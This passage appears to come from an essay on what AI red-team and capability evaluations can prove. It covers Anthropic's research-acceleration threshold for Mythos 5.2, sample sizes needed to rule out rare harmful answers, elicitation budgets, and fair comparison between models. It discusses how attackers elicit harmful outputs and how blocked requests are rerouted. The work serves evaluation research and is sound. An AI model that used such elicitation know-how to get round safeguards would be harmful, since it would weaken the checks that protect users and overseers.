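Mowshowitz's sharper criticism concerns a numerical threshold in Anthropic's policy, which is met if AI has doubled the speed of the company's research. The Mythos 5.2 system card said that it hadn't. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by METR, published a few days earlier, that put the acceleration at 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Because the interval includes two, the estimate doesn't show that the true figure is below two. It also doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold, because it was for a different internal model, though one that Mowshowitz considers reasonably close in ability. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic disclosed the day after the release that it had determined it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current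 ones.

### Can any number of failures be enough?

A sceptic might say that none of this can establish absence, since someone may find a better prompt tomorrow. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that a test shows the least a model can do, but not how much more it could do. It adds that testing for misuse works only if the testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Very rare behaviour is also hard to rule out because it takes so many tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* considers two models, one of which gives harmful answers half as often as the other. It calculates how many harmless answers it takes to raise the odds that the model being tested is the safer one by a factor of ten. It takes 458 if the worse model's rate of harmful answers is 1%, and about 46,000 if that rate is 0.01%.

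This is a good objection to claiming that a model could never do something under any conditions, but few decisions depend on that claim. A regulator may need to know only whether a team with a month and a certain budget could get a model to succeed more than 10% of the time, and an evaluator can test that by giving her own team the same month and budget. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation in a similar way, to represent attackers with different skills and resources. The conclusion can be well supported now, though it will need retesting when better tools appear. A few missing capabilities can be established without a test. The version of GPT-4 that Kamradt tested accepted at most 128,000 tokens, so it couldn't have found a sentence in a single prompt of 200,000.

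Another objection is that users see a model's default behaviour, so what an expert can get from it is irrelevant. That is largely right for someone choosing a product, but the test prompts should then resemble ordinary use, and existing benchmark prompts may not. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared two collections of harmful requests with about 9,000 real messages to chatbots. By one measure of wording, the harmful requests were about three times as similar to one another as to the real messages.

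Default behaviour can also come from a different model. Help Net Security reports that when Claude Fable 5.2 blocks a request about biology, Anthropic answers with the older Opus 5 instead. A customer could use the resulting failures to predict how Fable will perform for them in biology, but not to judge what Fable itself can do. Mythos 5.2 has the same underlying model as Fable, and Anthropic gives approved organisations access to Mythos with fewer restrictions.

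Comparisons are also unfair when evaluators keep working on one model until it succeeds but give up early on another, because the any-success rule then favors whichever model gets the most attention. Giving every model the same 40 hours reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if engineers spent years developing their standard prompts on GPT-4. One remedy is to record how much work each success took. If a reference model first succeeded after 200 hours and the target has had only ten, the evaluator should compare them at ten hours, when neither had succeeded. The reference model's later success shows that a model with the capability can fail for ten hours, so the target's failure over the same period is weak evidence that it lacks the capability.
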